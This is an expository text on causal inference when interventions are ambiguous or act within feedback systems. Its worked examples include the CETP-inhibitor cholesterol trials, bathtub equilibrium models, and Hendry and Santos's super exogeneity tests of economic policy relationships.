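Sometimes the side variable is part of the variable being manipulated. Cholesterol travels in the blood in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but researchers know only total cholesterol. The population shares below follow from their figures.

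| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people whose total is medium, 61 per cent have heart disease. But if a doctor sets someone's total to medium, that person's risk becomes 10 per cent or 80 per cent, depending on which part the treatment raises. A randomised trial of one treatment would give one of these figures and would not show that another treatment could produce the other.

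The formula for side effects shows why no single number gives the effect of raising total cholesterol by 1. Suppose the total is H + L, where H is HDL and L is LDL, and the outcome is cH + dL. An action that changes H by a and L by b raises the total by 1 whenever a + b = 1, and it changes the outcome by ca + db. With c = −1 and d = 2, raising HDL alone changes the outcome by −1, raising LDL alone changes it by 2, and raising LDL by 3 while lowering HDL by 2 changes it by 8. All such actions have the same effect only when c equals d.

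Spirtes and Scheines's second example is of that kind. The risk of heart disease is 30 per cent for everyone with medium total cholesterol, whether their HDL or their LDL is high, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on that risk. But it has no definite effect on another illness in the example, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of those with low HDL.

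Data can help tell the two situations apart. In the first example, the parts make an eightfold difference even when a person's total is known, whereas in the second they add no information about the person's heart. If nobody has measured HDL, the illness that depends on it can be used instead. Without such evidence, Spirtes and Scheines prefer to report the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent, or to say that they can't tell.

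Researchers have had a similar argument about body mass index. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog on causal inference, quotes critics of studies of obesity and mortality who say that different ways of changing a person's index to the same value may lead to different risks of death, so a study has to specify the method. They call this a failure of consistency, the condition that someone who already has a given index fares as they would if an intervention had set it there. Pearl objects that consistency is a theorem, not an assumption. But the theorem applies within a model where body mass index has its own effect. If fat and muscle affect mortality differently, that model is wrong in the same way as one with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease.

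### Torcetrapib

People with low HDL have more heart disease, so drug companies looked for ways to raise HDL. One was to block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL into LDL and similar particles. The review *Obicetrapib* traces the idea to the 1990 discovery that people born without working CETP had very high HDL and seemed to have less coronary disease. Blocking the protein in rabbits also prevented their arteries from clogging, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

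Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first such drug to reach a large trial, called ILLUMINATE. All 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and a random half also took torcetrapib. NEJM Clinician reports that the trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. It stopped in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on atorvastatin alone.

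| Measure | Result with torcetrapib |
|---|---|
| HDL | Up 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL |
| LDL | Down 25% |
| Systolic blood pressure | Up 5.4 mm Hg |
| Major cardiovascular events | 25% higher risk (95% confidence interval 9 to 44%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 58% higher risk (14 to 119%) |

The drug changed both kinds of cholesterol as its makers had hoped. Anyone judging it by those two measures alone would have called it a success.

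### A side effect or the wrong lever

One explanation is that torcetrapib harmed patients by a route unrelated to cholesterol. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of drug dosing, attributes the deaths to higher blood pressure, shifts in blood salts and a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Jørgensen and colleagues show that blaming a side effect after a trial has failed can protect any model from refutation, but in this case there is separate evidence. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that torcetrapib also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, so the rise can't come from blocking CETP. Within the trial, torcetrapib patients whose potassium fell by more than the median had a higher risk of death.

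This shows that torcetrapib had a side effect, but not that raising HDL would have helped without it. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that it would not have. If the usual assumptions were right, the fall in LDL should have cut mortality by 25 per cent and the rise in HDL should have cut it by 75 per cent. The paper says mortality rose by 25 per cent instead, so a side effect would have had to add about 125 per cent. In the trial, the 25 per cent increase was in cardiovascular events, not mortality.

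The two benefits should be combined by multiplying the remaining risks, because adding the percentage reductions would imply that nobody dies. Multiplying also makes the argument stronger. The expected risk would be 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19 of the usual risk, so a side effect would have had to multiply it by almost 7 to reach 1.25. That is hard to believe of a drug that raised blood pressure by 5 mm Hg.

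But if raising HDL does nothing, that doesn't explain the harm either. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health who has led several cholesterol trials, gives a rule of thumb in the interview *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL cuts cardiovascular risk by 22 per cent. If patients started at 80 mg/dL, torcetrapib lowered their LDL by 20 mg/dL, which should have cut their risk by about 12 per cent. So even if raising HDL does nothing, something else about the drug must have raised their risk by about 40 per cent, or by 25 per cent if the trial was too short for the lower LDL to help. It is therefore possible both that raising HDL does nothing and that the drug did harm in another way, and the later evidence suggests that both are true.

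That evidence comes mostly from other drugs that block CETP.

| Drug | HDL | LDL | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | Up 31–40% | No change | No difference |
| Evacetrapib | Up 133% | Down 31% | No difference |
| Anacetrapib | Up 104% | All non-HDL cholesterol down 18% | 9% fewer major coronary events |
| Obicetrapib | Up 140% | Down 38% | Large trial still running |

Dalcetrapib is the cleanest test of HDL, because it left LDL alone and lacked torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that the drug brought no cardiovascular benefit. In the formula, a was large, b was close to zero and the result was zero, so c must be close to zero too.

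Anacetrapib did help, in a trial of about 30,000 people called REVEAL. It lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL, which by Ray's rule should give a benefit of about 10 per cent. The actual benefit was 9 per cent, so the fall in non-HDL cholesterol can account for all of it without any contribution from the doubling of HDL. Evacetrapib fits less well, because the fall in LDL should have produced some benefit. Its trial stopped after about two years, which may have been too soon to see one.

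The genetic evidence requires the same care as the drug trials. *Obicetrapib* cites the Copenhagen City Heart Study, in which people with either of two common variants that weaken CETP had fewer cardiovascular events and deaths. But such variants raise HDL and also lower LDL, so they are fat-hand interventions too. NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) says that genomic studies attribute the protection to lower LDL. The company sells obicetrapib as an LDL-lowering drug, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but independent work supports it. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that carriers of a variant in a different gene, one that raises HDL but barely affects LDL, had heart attacks about as often as non-carriers.

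Obicetrapib is the newest drug of the class. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled 2,884 patients who took it or a placebo for a year. Events were less common with the drug, but only 123 patients had one, according to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid-Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk*. NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) reports that patients' levels of LDL, HDL and two other blood fats during treatment were all associated with their risk. Because obicetrapib changes all four at once, those associations can't show which of them matters.

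The European Commission approved obicetrapib for lowering cholesterol in September 2026 but still requires the final results of PREVAIL, a trial of about 9,000 patients, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026). Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* says the company expects interim results in early 2027. In the pooled trials, obicetrapib lowered LDL by about 30 mg/dL more than the placebo did. Ray's rule predicts that this difference would reduce events by about 18 per cent. If PREVAIL finds a reduction near that figure, little of the benefit could be attributed to HDL, as before. A much larger benefit would reopen the question of HDL's role, though one of the other fats might also be responsible.

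The drugs in all these trials raised HDL by blocking CETP, and HDL cholesterol may be a total across different kinds of particles. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* mentions the possibility that torcetrapib produced HDL particles that work badly or even damage arteries. The trials are therefore strong evidence against raising HDL in this way, but weaker evidence about treatments that would change the particles differently.

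### Detecting side effects

The simplest precaution is to measure more than the lever and the goal, though this only helps if someone thinks of the right variable. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial of torcetrapib in 900 patients that was large enough to detect a rise of 2.8 mm Hg in blood pressure. Ultrasound scans also showed no overall improvement in the patients' arteries, although their HDL had risen by 52 per cent.

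Another method is to apply the intervention while holding fixed the variable it is meant to change, as when a trial compares dummy pills with no pills. The rats without CETP allowed this test for torcetrapib, because any effect the drug had on them must have bypassed CETP. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* notes that other CETP blockers need not share such effects.

Trying several interventions on the same lever, as the school could with its own teachers and paid outsiders, can also give the true effect if someone measures the side variable. With the two sprays, the farmer can write one equation for each:

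6c + 3d = −3

5c + d = 2

The solution is c = 1 and d = −3, so killing aphids does help. We can find both values because the sprays kill aphids and bees in different proportions. A third spray with a different ratio would test this account. If it kills four tenths of the aphids and one tenth of the bees, the yield should rise by 1 per cent. Any other result would suggest that the sprays affect something the farmer hasn't counted, such as ladybirds.

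LDL has passed a demanding version of this test. Ray says that lowering it through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease. Five unrelated mechanisms are unlikely to share a side effect that protects the heart. Ray therefore expects a benefit from enlicitide, a pill approved in July 2026 before any trial had measured its effect on heart attacks.

Lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, has not passed this test. Genetic studies indicate that it causes heart disease. Yet the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that, in a trial of more than 8,300 patients, pelacarsen lowered it by an average of 78 per cent without significantly reducing cardiovascular events. Ray still thinks it is a cause, and suggests that lowering it may take longer to work, or may help only people who have higher levels or whose other risks are uncontrolled.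 A gene variant acts from birth, whereas these patients already had heart disease and were taking other treatments, so the gene and the drug are different interventions on the same variable. With only one large trial of one drug, it is too early to say which difference matters.

Algorithms can also search for unknown targets. Suppose the school buys a programme without knowing what it changes, and has separate measures of practice, skill and scores. Squires and colleagues count a variable as a target only if the programme changes its distribution given every possible set of the other variables. If the programme is coaching that adds 6 points to each score, then skill at a given score falls by 5. But skill at a given level of practice stays the same, so skill is not a target. The overall distribution of practice also stays the same, so practice is not a target either. Scores rise whichever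 variables are held fixed, so the programme must act on scores. With hundreds of variables there are too many sets to check, so Squires and colleagues' algorithm uses a faster search.

The definition fails when two changes cancel. Suppose B := A + noise, where A and the noise both have variance 1. An action halves the effect of A and raises the variance of the noise to 1.75. The variance of B is still 2, so B wrongly appears untouched in the comparison that ignores A. The same data would fit a model in which B causes A and the action changed A.

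Recent methods can handle more complicated systems. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) uses neural networks to infer the causal diagram and the targets together, even when the system contains feedback and nonlinear relationships. It favours explanations with few targets, and in the paper's tests it recovered both the diagram and the targets better than earlier methods. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (Schneider, Lorch and colleagues, 2025) also uses information about the intervention itself, such as a drug's dose or chemical properties. The model learns how these features relate to the mechanisms a drug alters, so it can make predictions for drugs and doses outside its training data. It worked well for new doses on single-cell data.

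SCOUT assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes, but whether that holds for torcetrapib is in dispute. Suppose the data contained only HDL and heart attacks. After treatment, heart attacks would be more common at any given level of HDL than in the old records, so SCOUT would list heart attacks as a second target of the drug. That would be correct if the drug had a side effect that caused heart attacks, but the same pattern would appear if it had no side effects and HDL were only a marker for something else that affects heart attack risk. To tell these cases apart, researchers needed dalcetrapib, which raised HDL without raising blood pressure.

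## Working out the effect after feedback has settled

An intervention that changes only its target variable can still have one effect in the first minute and another an hour later. This happens in systems with feedback, where a variable affects itself through other variables. After a disturbance, such a system often keeps moving until it reaches an equilibrium, where its variables stop changing. Many records describe systems that have already settled, and the relationships they show may not hold when someone intervenes.

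### Reading causes from the order of solution

In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to find the direction of causation in equations that do not show it. Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, explains the method with the gas law, which in suitable units is pressure × volume = temperature. Suppose a rigid container fixes a gas's volume at 5 and a water bath fixes its temperature at 50. Calculating the pressure, which is 10, requires both values, so volume and temperature are causes of pressure.

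Suppose the gas is instead under a piston that is free to move, with a weight on top. The weight fixes the pressure at 10, the bath fixes the temperature at 50, and the gas law gives a volume of 5. The law and the numbers are the same, but volume is now an effect of pressure.

*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) describes a general procedure, which is to find the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solve it, put the values into the remaining equations, and repeat. A variable is a direct cause of the variables in a later group if its value was needed to solve that group. Haavelmo's equations for consumption and income have to be solved together, so the procedure puts the two variables in the same group and gives no causal order between them.

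The user still has to state which variables are set from outside. The equation "room temperature = thermometer reading" has no causal direction until the user adds that the temperature does not depend on the thermometer.

### The bathtub

In 1994, Yumi Iwasaki and Simon applied the method to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. In the version here, flows are in litres a minute, depth is in centimetres, and each centimetre of depth holds 10 litres.

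inflow = 10

drain size = 2

pressure = depth

outflow = drain size × pressure

rise in depth per minute = (inflow − outflow)/10

At any moment, the water already in the tub determines the depth. Depth sets the pressure, pressure and drain size set the outflow, and the outflow affects how fast the depth changes.

Once the depth stops changing, the last equation becomes outflow = inflow, and the equations are solved in a different order. The inflow of 10 gives an outflow of 10. With a drain of size 2, that outflow requires a pressure of 5, which gives a depth of 5. Causation in the settled tub therefore runs from inflow to outflow to pressure to depth, with the last three in the reverse of their earlier order.

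Suppose someone enlarges the drain to 4.

| Minutes after the change | Depth | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10.2 |
| Settled | 2.5 | 10.0 |

The outflow doubles at first, but the falling depth brings it back to where it started. The equilibrium ordering predicts this settled result correctly because it has the drain affecting pressure and depth but not outflow. It also correctly predicts what would happen if someone moved the tub to the moon, a question Blom and colleagues raise. Water there weighs about a sixth as much, so pressure = depth/6. The outflow still has to be 10 and the pressure 5, so the water settles at a depth of 30.

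The equilibrium ordering gives the wrong answer if someone holds the depth at 8 by topping up the tub from a hose. Depth comes last in that ordering, so holding it should leave the outflow at 10, but the pressure rises to 8 and the outflow to 16. The rule that outflow equals inflow from the tap fails because the hose supplies the other 6 litres a minute.

A single bucket of 30 litres would also bring the depth to 8 and the outflow to 16. But the depth would then fall back towards 5, getting halfway there in about three and a half minutes. The equilibrium model gives the correct result for the bucket, since adding water once has no lasting effect here. Weinberger calls an action like the bucket's a shock and one like the hose's a clamp.

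Haavelmo's relation between pedal and speed has the same weakness as the bathtub rule, because it assumes that the engine's pull equals the resistance. If a truck tows the car at 100 kilometres an hour with the pedal at 20 millimetres, the resistance is 1,000 while the engine still pulls with 800.

### Intervening before or after the system settles

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, compared two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. The first applies the intervention to the equations for the moving system and then lets the system settle. The second applies it to the equations for the settled system, replacing one equation and keeping the rest. Anyone who fits a causal model to settled data and reasons from it is using the second method, but real systems follow the first. Dash proved that the two can give different answers, as they do when someone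 holds the bath's depth at 8.

The second method can predict an equilibrium that does not exist. Suppose someone wants a deeper bath and has records of settled tubs with drains of size 2. In those records, the depth in centimetres is half the outflow in litres a minute, and in the equilibrium ordering outflow causes depth. The method therefore predicts that forcing the outflow up to 12 litres a minute will raise the depth to 6 centimetres. But if a pump replaces the drain and removes 12 litres a minute while the tap supplies 10, the depth falls by 0.2 centimetres a minute, and the tub is empty after 25 minutes.

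Dash's example is the gas under a free piston. In the equilibrium model, a greater force on the underside of the piston goes with higher pressure and a smaller volume, so someone who wanted to lower the piston might push on it from below. The piston would instead accelerate upwards and out of the cylinder. The mistake is obvious with a piston, but Dash asks the reader to imagine that its height represents the level of cancer in a group of patients, where the equations are less well known.

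Whether the two methods agree depends on how the settling variable affects its own rate of change. Dash calls a variable self-regulating if it affects its own rate of change directly, and proves that the methods agree when such a variable settles. In a more detailed model of the bathtub, pressure and outflow each take a moment to adjust, and both are self-regulating. Depth is not, because it affects its own rate of change only through pressure and outflow. Dash proves that the methods must disagree about some intervention when a variable like depth settles, provided that the model keeps the next variable in the feedback loop and that neither the moving nor the settled system has equations that must be solved together.

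A less detailed model can therefore be safer. Without pressure and outflow, the model of the settled tub has one rule, depth = inflow/drain size. Holding the depth at 8 then produces no false prediction, because the model predicts no other effects. Dash finds this disturbing because researchers are used to adding or removing detail for convenience.

The problem also affects models that algorithms learn from data. Dash simulated a similar bathtub and took 10,000 records at each of 29 times after the start. A standard algorithm, which infers causal diagrams from statistical independence between variables, recovered four different diagrams as the tub's variables settled one after another. The last was the equilibrium ordering. Between 20 and 750 time steps, the algorithm recovered none of the four. More records of settled tubs would strengthen the statistical support for the equilibrium diagram,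 even though it wrongly predicts the effect of holding the depth fixed.

Dash recommends learning models of rates of change instead, but admits that this is hard to do completely. Every measurement takes some time, and fast mechanisms may settle before it ends.

### Holding a variable and letting it go

Weinberger accepts Dash's mathematics but not the conclusion that the equilibrium model is defective. Suppose someone heats the gas from 50 to 60. If the piston can move freely, the volume rises from 5 to 6 and the pressure stays at 10. If a pin holds the piston in place, the volume stays at 5 and the pressure rises to 12. Each case has its own correct model. Inserting the pin changes the gas's equilibrium instead of only disturbing the gas for a moment, so Weinberger sees no reason to expect that pinning the piston before working out where a free one would settle will give the same result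 as pinning it afterwards.

Dash objects that the free-piston model makes a false prediction when someone inserts the pin. But the pinned-piston model can't predict what happens when someone pulls the pin out. The usual notation uses "do" for holding a variable fixed, and equilibrium models have no symbol for releasing one, so only the first failure counts as a false prediction. Weinberger considers it arbitrary to reject the free-piston model on this basis and keep the pinned-piston model.

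This defence works only if pressure really causes volume under the free piston, and it is hard to name an action that sets the pressure alone. A heavier weight first pushes the piston down, and the smaller volume then raises the pressure. Weinberger argues that volume must be the variable that responds, because heating the gas changes the settled volume but not the settled pressure. But heating changes a parameter of the relationship instead of the value of pressure, and Weinberger does not claim to have shown that the two kinds of intervention are always interchangeable.

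Weinberger argues persuasively that an equilibrium model can be correct for the system it describes. Dash's warning still matters to someone choosing which variable to intervene on because, as Weinberger acknowledges, an equilibrium model doesn't indicate which variables must be left free. In the drain example, enlarging the drain from 2 to 4 leaves the settled outflow at 10 if nobody controls the depth. If someone holds the depth at 8, the same change raises the outflow from 16 to 32 for as long as the hose can maintain that depth.

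### Listing what each equation survives

One repair is to label each equation with the interventions under which it holds. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, call the result a causal constraints model. Their simplest example is that supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. The list for the bathtub would be as follows.

| Equation | Stops applying when someone sets |
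|---|---|
| pressure = depth | the pressure |
| outflow = drain size × pressure | the outflow |
| outflow = inflow | the depth |

Holding the depth at 8 removes the third equation, and the other two correctly give a pressure of 8 and an outflow of 16. Pumping out 12 litres a minute removes the second equation but leaves the third, which becomes 12 = 10, so the equations have no solution and the tub has no equilibrium.

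Ordinary structural equations for the settled values can't always do this. In a common type of chemical reaction, an enzyme binds to a substance called the substrate to form a complex, which then turns into a product and releases the enzyme. In one of the paper's simulations, substrate arrives at a rate of 0.4, and the complex turns into product at a rate of 1.1 times its amount. If an experimenter held the complex at 0.3, product would form at a rate of only 0.33, so substrate would accumulate without end. If nobody intervenes, the reaction may settle, at amounts that depend on how much enzyme was there at the start. Blom, Bongers and Mooij prove that no set of structural equations for the four settled amounts captures all of this, whereas a causal constraints model does. The drawback is that causal constraints models do not yet come with diagrams.

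Blom, van Diepen and Mooij supply a diagram with separate nodes for equations and variables. In the settled tub, the equation that links pressure and depth is clustered with depth, because it is the one solved for depth. Moving the tub to the moon alters that equation, so the diagram correctly shows that depth may change and pressure will not. With a diagram of variables alone, someone might describe the same move as an intervention on pressure, because gravity determines how much pressure a given depth produces, and then expect the pressure to change. Describing an action by the equation it alters is safer. The diagram covers changes to the numbers in an equation and some replacements of a whole equation. But holding the depth constant removes the equation that determined the outflow, so one has to work out the ordering again.

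The two camps still disagree about diagrams without equation nodes. Weinberger objects that Blom and Mooij's later work departs from the rest of the literature by denying that the kind of diagram Iwasaki and Simon used can be read causally. Newer work also deals with hidden common causes. For example, *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) uses different kinds of line for equilibrium relationships and confounding.

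### When the system cancels a lasting push

The larger drain is permanent, but its effect on outflow disappears. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) call this perfect adaptation, meaning that a variable responds to a lasting change at first, then returns to its original value as the system settles. They also study it in models of viral infection, chemical reactions and signalling between proteins.

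Perfect adaptation can hide a cause. Across settled tubs with the same inflow and different drains, outflow is always 10, so a statistical test would find no link between drain size and outflow. In an example from Weinberger, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat may make the room warmer after five minutes but not after an hour. The main example in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. Weinberger argues that such hidden links should be widespread but don't prevent causal inference, because models at different time scales can each be right.

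Perfect adaptation can also lead an algorithm to infer a misleading arrow. Suppose a dripping second tap adds a little unrecorded water to each tub. In records of settled tubs, inflow is related to outflow and outflow to depth, but among tubs with equal outflow, inflow is unrelated to depth. Blom and Mooij describe a simple algorithm that looks for this pattern. Given that outflow does not affect inflow, the algorithm would conclude that outflow causes depth and that no hidden common cause links them. Since deeper tubs have more outflow, this would suggest installing the pump to make a bath deeper. Blom and Mooij suggest that perfect adaptation may explain why the arrows algorithms infer from protein data do not always match those that biologists have agreed on.

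*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) argues that engineers, biologists and researchers on causation all mistake regulated variables for variables that someone is holding constant. In the bathtub, the outflow returns to 10 only because it first rose to 20 and lowered the water level. If something had held the outflow at 10 throughout, the water level would never have fallen.

### Transient and lasting effects

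A trial in a regulated system can give different answers depending on when it ends. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, illustrate this with a model of a tumour that grows quickly at first and then slows as it approaches a maximum volume. With the paper's growth rate, starting volume and maximum volume, a treatment on day 10 kills more than half of the cells and returns the tumour to its size on day 0. The tumour then regrows along the same curve, ten days late.

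| Day | Volume without treatment | Volume with treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 2% |

Researchers would find a useful treatment effect if they ended the trial on day 20, but almost none if they ended it on day 40. Both results would be correct for the day they were measured.

Steele and colleagues propose a second test alongside the usual comparison at a fixed date. A treatment has no effect on the system's dynamics if an untreated system could have followed the same path from a different starting point or time. The treatment in the table does not change the dynamics, because the treated curve is the untreated one shifted by ten days. A drug that lowered the maximum volume from 0.85 to 0.40 would change them, because the tumour would shrink to 0.40 and stay there, which no untreated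 tumour of its size would do. Steele and colleagues do not dismiss transient effects, and a ten-day delay could matter to a patient if doctors could repeat it.

For lasting change, the paper recommends acting on parts of the system that the system itself does not affect, such as the maximum volume, instead of on quantities inside the feedback loop. This is sound advice, but it does not guarantee a lasting effect on the goal. For example, nothing in the bathtub affects the size of its drain. Enlarging the drain changes the dynamics and has a lasting effect on depth, but the outflow still returns to 10.

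A single push inside the loop can also have a permanent effect if the system has more than one possible equilibrium, as Steele and colleagues note. In the enzyme reaction, for example, the substrate settles at 0.80 with the rates in Blom, Bongers and Mooij's simulation and one unit of enzyme in total, counting both free and bound. Adding another unit once permanently lowers that level to 0.31, because the reaction never uses up the enzyme.

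Steele and colleagues define these effects but don't yet offer a method for estimating them. They expect estimation to be harder when measurements are infrequent or irregular. In the tumour example, measurements on days 20, 30 and 40 can distinguish a ten-day delay from a permanent reduction of 26 per cent, but a single measurement on day 20 can't.

### Questions to ask of a lever in a regulated system

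Suppose a landlord wants to warm a room that a thermostat keeps at 20°C. It is 0°C outside, and the boiler supplies the 2 kilowatts that the room loses. The landlord is considering adding a half-kilowatt electric heater.

| Question | Answer for the heater |
|---|---|
| Does a change in the goal set off a response that reverses it? | Yes. As the room warms, the thermostat turns the boiler down. In other systems the response may come from people who change their expectations. |
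| Is the action a single push, a lasting change, or a way of holding something constant? | It is a lasting change in the supply of heat. It does not hold the temperature constant. |
| How long must the benefit last, and when will anyone measure it? | The landlord wants a warm room all winter. A reading after ten minutes could show a gain that is gone after an hour. |
| What changes to absorb the push? | The boiler's output falls to 1.5 kilowatts, so the heater saves fuel without warming the room. |
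| How large a push can the system absorb? | Up to 2 kilowatts. With a 3-kilowatt heater, the boiler would switch off and the room would settle at 30°C. |
| Could the action disable the feedback? | Yes, if the heater stands beside the thermostat. The boiler would then turn down too far and leave the rest of the room cold. |
| Did the records come from a system with the same variables held and the same ones left free? | Records from rooms without a thermostat would show that heaters work, but they don't apply here. |

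To make the room warmer for the whole winter, the landlord should turn the thermostat up. At 22°C the boiler would supply 2.2 kilowatts.

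## Testing the relationship on past changes of policy

The landlord could learn what the thermostat does by comparing the room's records from before and after someone installed it. An economist with one country's statistics can likewise check whether a relationship still held after a change of policy. The statistics must cover at least one change, because models with opposite policy implications can fit the records of a single policy equally well.

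### Two models that fit one policy equally well

Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, proved this for models of money and output. In a simplified version, let y be output and m the money supply, both measured as distances from normal. The central bank follows the rule

mₜ = −0.3yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where e is unpredictable. In the first model, all money affects output:

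yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + mₜ + uₜ

In the second, only unexpected money does:

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + (mₜ − expected mₜ) + uₜ

People know the rule, so they expect m to be −0.3yₜ₋₁. Substituting the rule into either model gives yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + eₜ + uₜ. The two models have the same errors in every quarter, so more data from this regime would not help us choose between them.

Suppose output is 4 above normal and the bank wants it back at 0. If the first model is right, the rule m = −0.8yₜ₋₁ will achieve this on average by the next quarter. If the second is right, output will still be 2 above normal, as it would be under any other rule that people can predict.

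Once the bank has adopted the new rule and people have learned it, the economist can estimate both equations again.

| Equation | Coefficient on last quarter's output, old rule | New rule, if all money matters | New rule, if only unexpected money matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all money | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| With unexpected money | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the policy rule changes, the correct equation keeps its coefficient and the incorrect one does not. *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* describes a test of this kind that Sargent ran with Salih Neftci on US data. They found that the rule for money had changed in 1965. If the equation with all money had been stable, a difference as large as the one they found would have had a probability of 0.002. For the equation with unexpected money, the probability was 0.062. In data from 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, the corresponding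 probabilities were 0.008 and 0.076. Sargent called the evidence fragmentary. Both probabilities for the equation with unexpected money were only slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold for rejection, so it is possible that neither equation was stable.

### Super exogeneity

Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983), in *Exogeneity*, named the property that such tests look for. One can split the joint distribution of a goal Y and a lever X into two parts:

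P(Y, X) = P(Y given X; φ₁) × P(X; φ₂)

Here φ₁ stands for the parameters of the equation for Y given X, and φ₂ for those of the process that generates X, which a new policy changes. X is super exogenous if two conditions hold. The first, weak exogeneity, is that an economist can learn the effect of interest from φ₁ alone, without modelling X. The second is that φ₁ stays the same when φ₂ changes. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write this as

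∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0 for every φ₂ in C

where C is a stated class of interventions.

Super exogeneity can fail in three ways. In the school example, the true effect of practice is 2, but motivation raises the regression slope to 2.5.

- The regression slope may differ from the effect. If the school raises everyone's practice by 2 units, skill rises by 4, but the regression predicts 5. Its intercept therefore drops by 1. In general, the intercept moves by (effect − slope) × (change in average X).
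- The slope may change although the effect does not. If the school adds random amounts of practice that double its variance, the slope falls to 2.25.
- The effect itself may change. Longer sessions might tire students, so that each unit of practice adds only 1.5 to skill.

### The test step by step

Hendry and Santos's test does not require anyone to know in advance when policy changed.

1. Fit an equation that predicts X from its own past and the past of other variables.
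2. Look for breaks in that equation. Create an indicator for every period, equal to 1 in that period and 0 in all others. Since there are as many indicators as periods, add half of them at a time, keep the significant ones from each half, and then test those together.
3. Add the indicators that remain to the equation for Y given X.
4. Test whether their coefficients are all zero.

Suppose the school has 100 weeks of records and lengthens its sessions in week 81, which raises practice by 2. Step 2 should pick out most of the last 20 weeks. If practice is super exogenous, the rise in practice accounts for the rise in skill, so the indicators add nothing. If motivation has inflated the slope to 2.5, the indicators' coefficients will be about −1.

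Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend testing first for any breaks, then for a second, a third and so on up to five. They use a 1 per cent significance level each time to keep the overall risk of a false alarm within 5 per cent. They also warn that if only a date chosen in advance is tested, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date.

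The conclusion depends on where the breaks fall.

| Breaks in the process for X | Breaks in the equation for Y given X | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Any | The data can't show whether the equation would survive a change in X's process |
| Some | None | The relationship survived these changes and is a reasonable guide to similar ones |
| Some | At the same dates | Do not use the equation to predict a policy that shifts X |
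| Some | Only at other dates | Something else changed the equation, perhaps an omitted cause |

Even the second result does not establish invariance to all changes. Engle, Hendry and Richard, as quoted by Vansteenberghe, wrote that past changes can refute invariance, but that invariance to all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted". If the school's slope stayed the same when practice rose by 2 units, that is little evidence that it would stay the same if practice rose by 6.

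Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, propose running a version of the test before adopting a policy.

### When a pass means little

A relationship can also pass because the test is too weak. In Hendry and Santos's simulations, the regression slope was 2 but the true effect was smaller, so the test should have rejected the relationship. The test's false alarm rate was about 2.5 per cent, and the table shows how often it detected the problem.

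| Shift in X, in standard deviations | 100 periods, effect 1 | 100 periods, effect 1.75 | 300 periods, effect 1 | 300 periods, effect 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 61% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 11% | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 42% | 100% | 91% |

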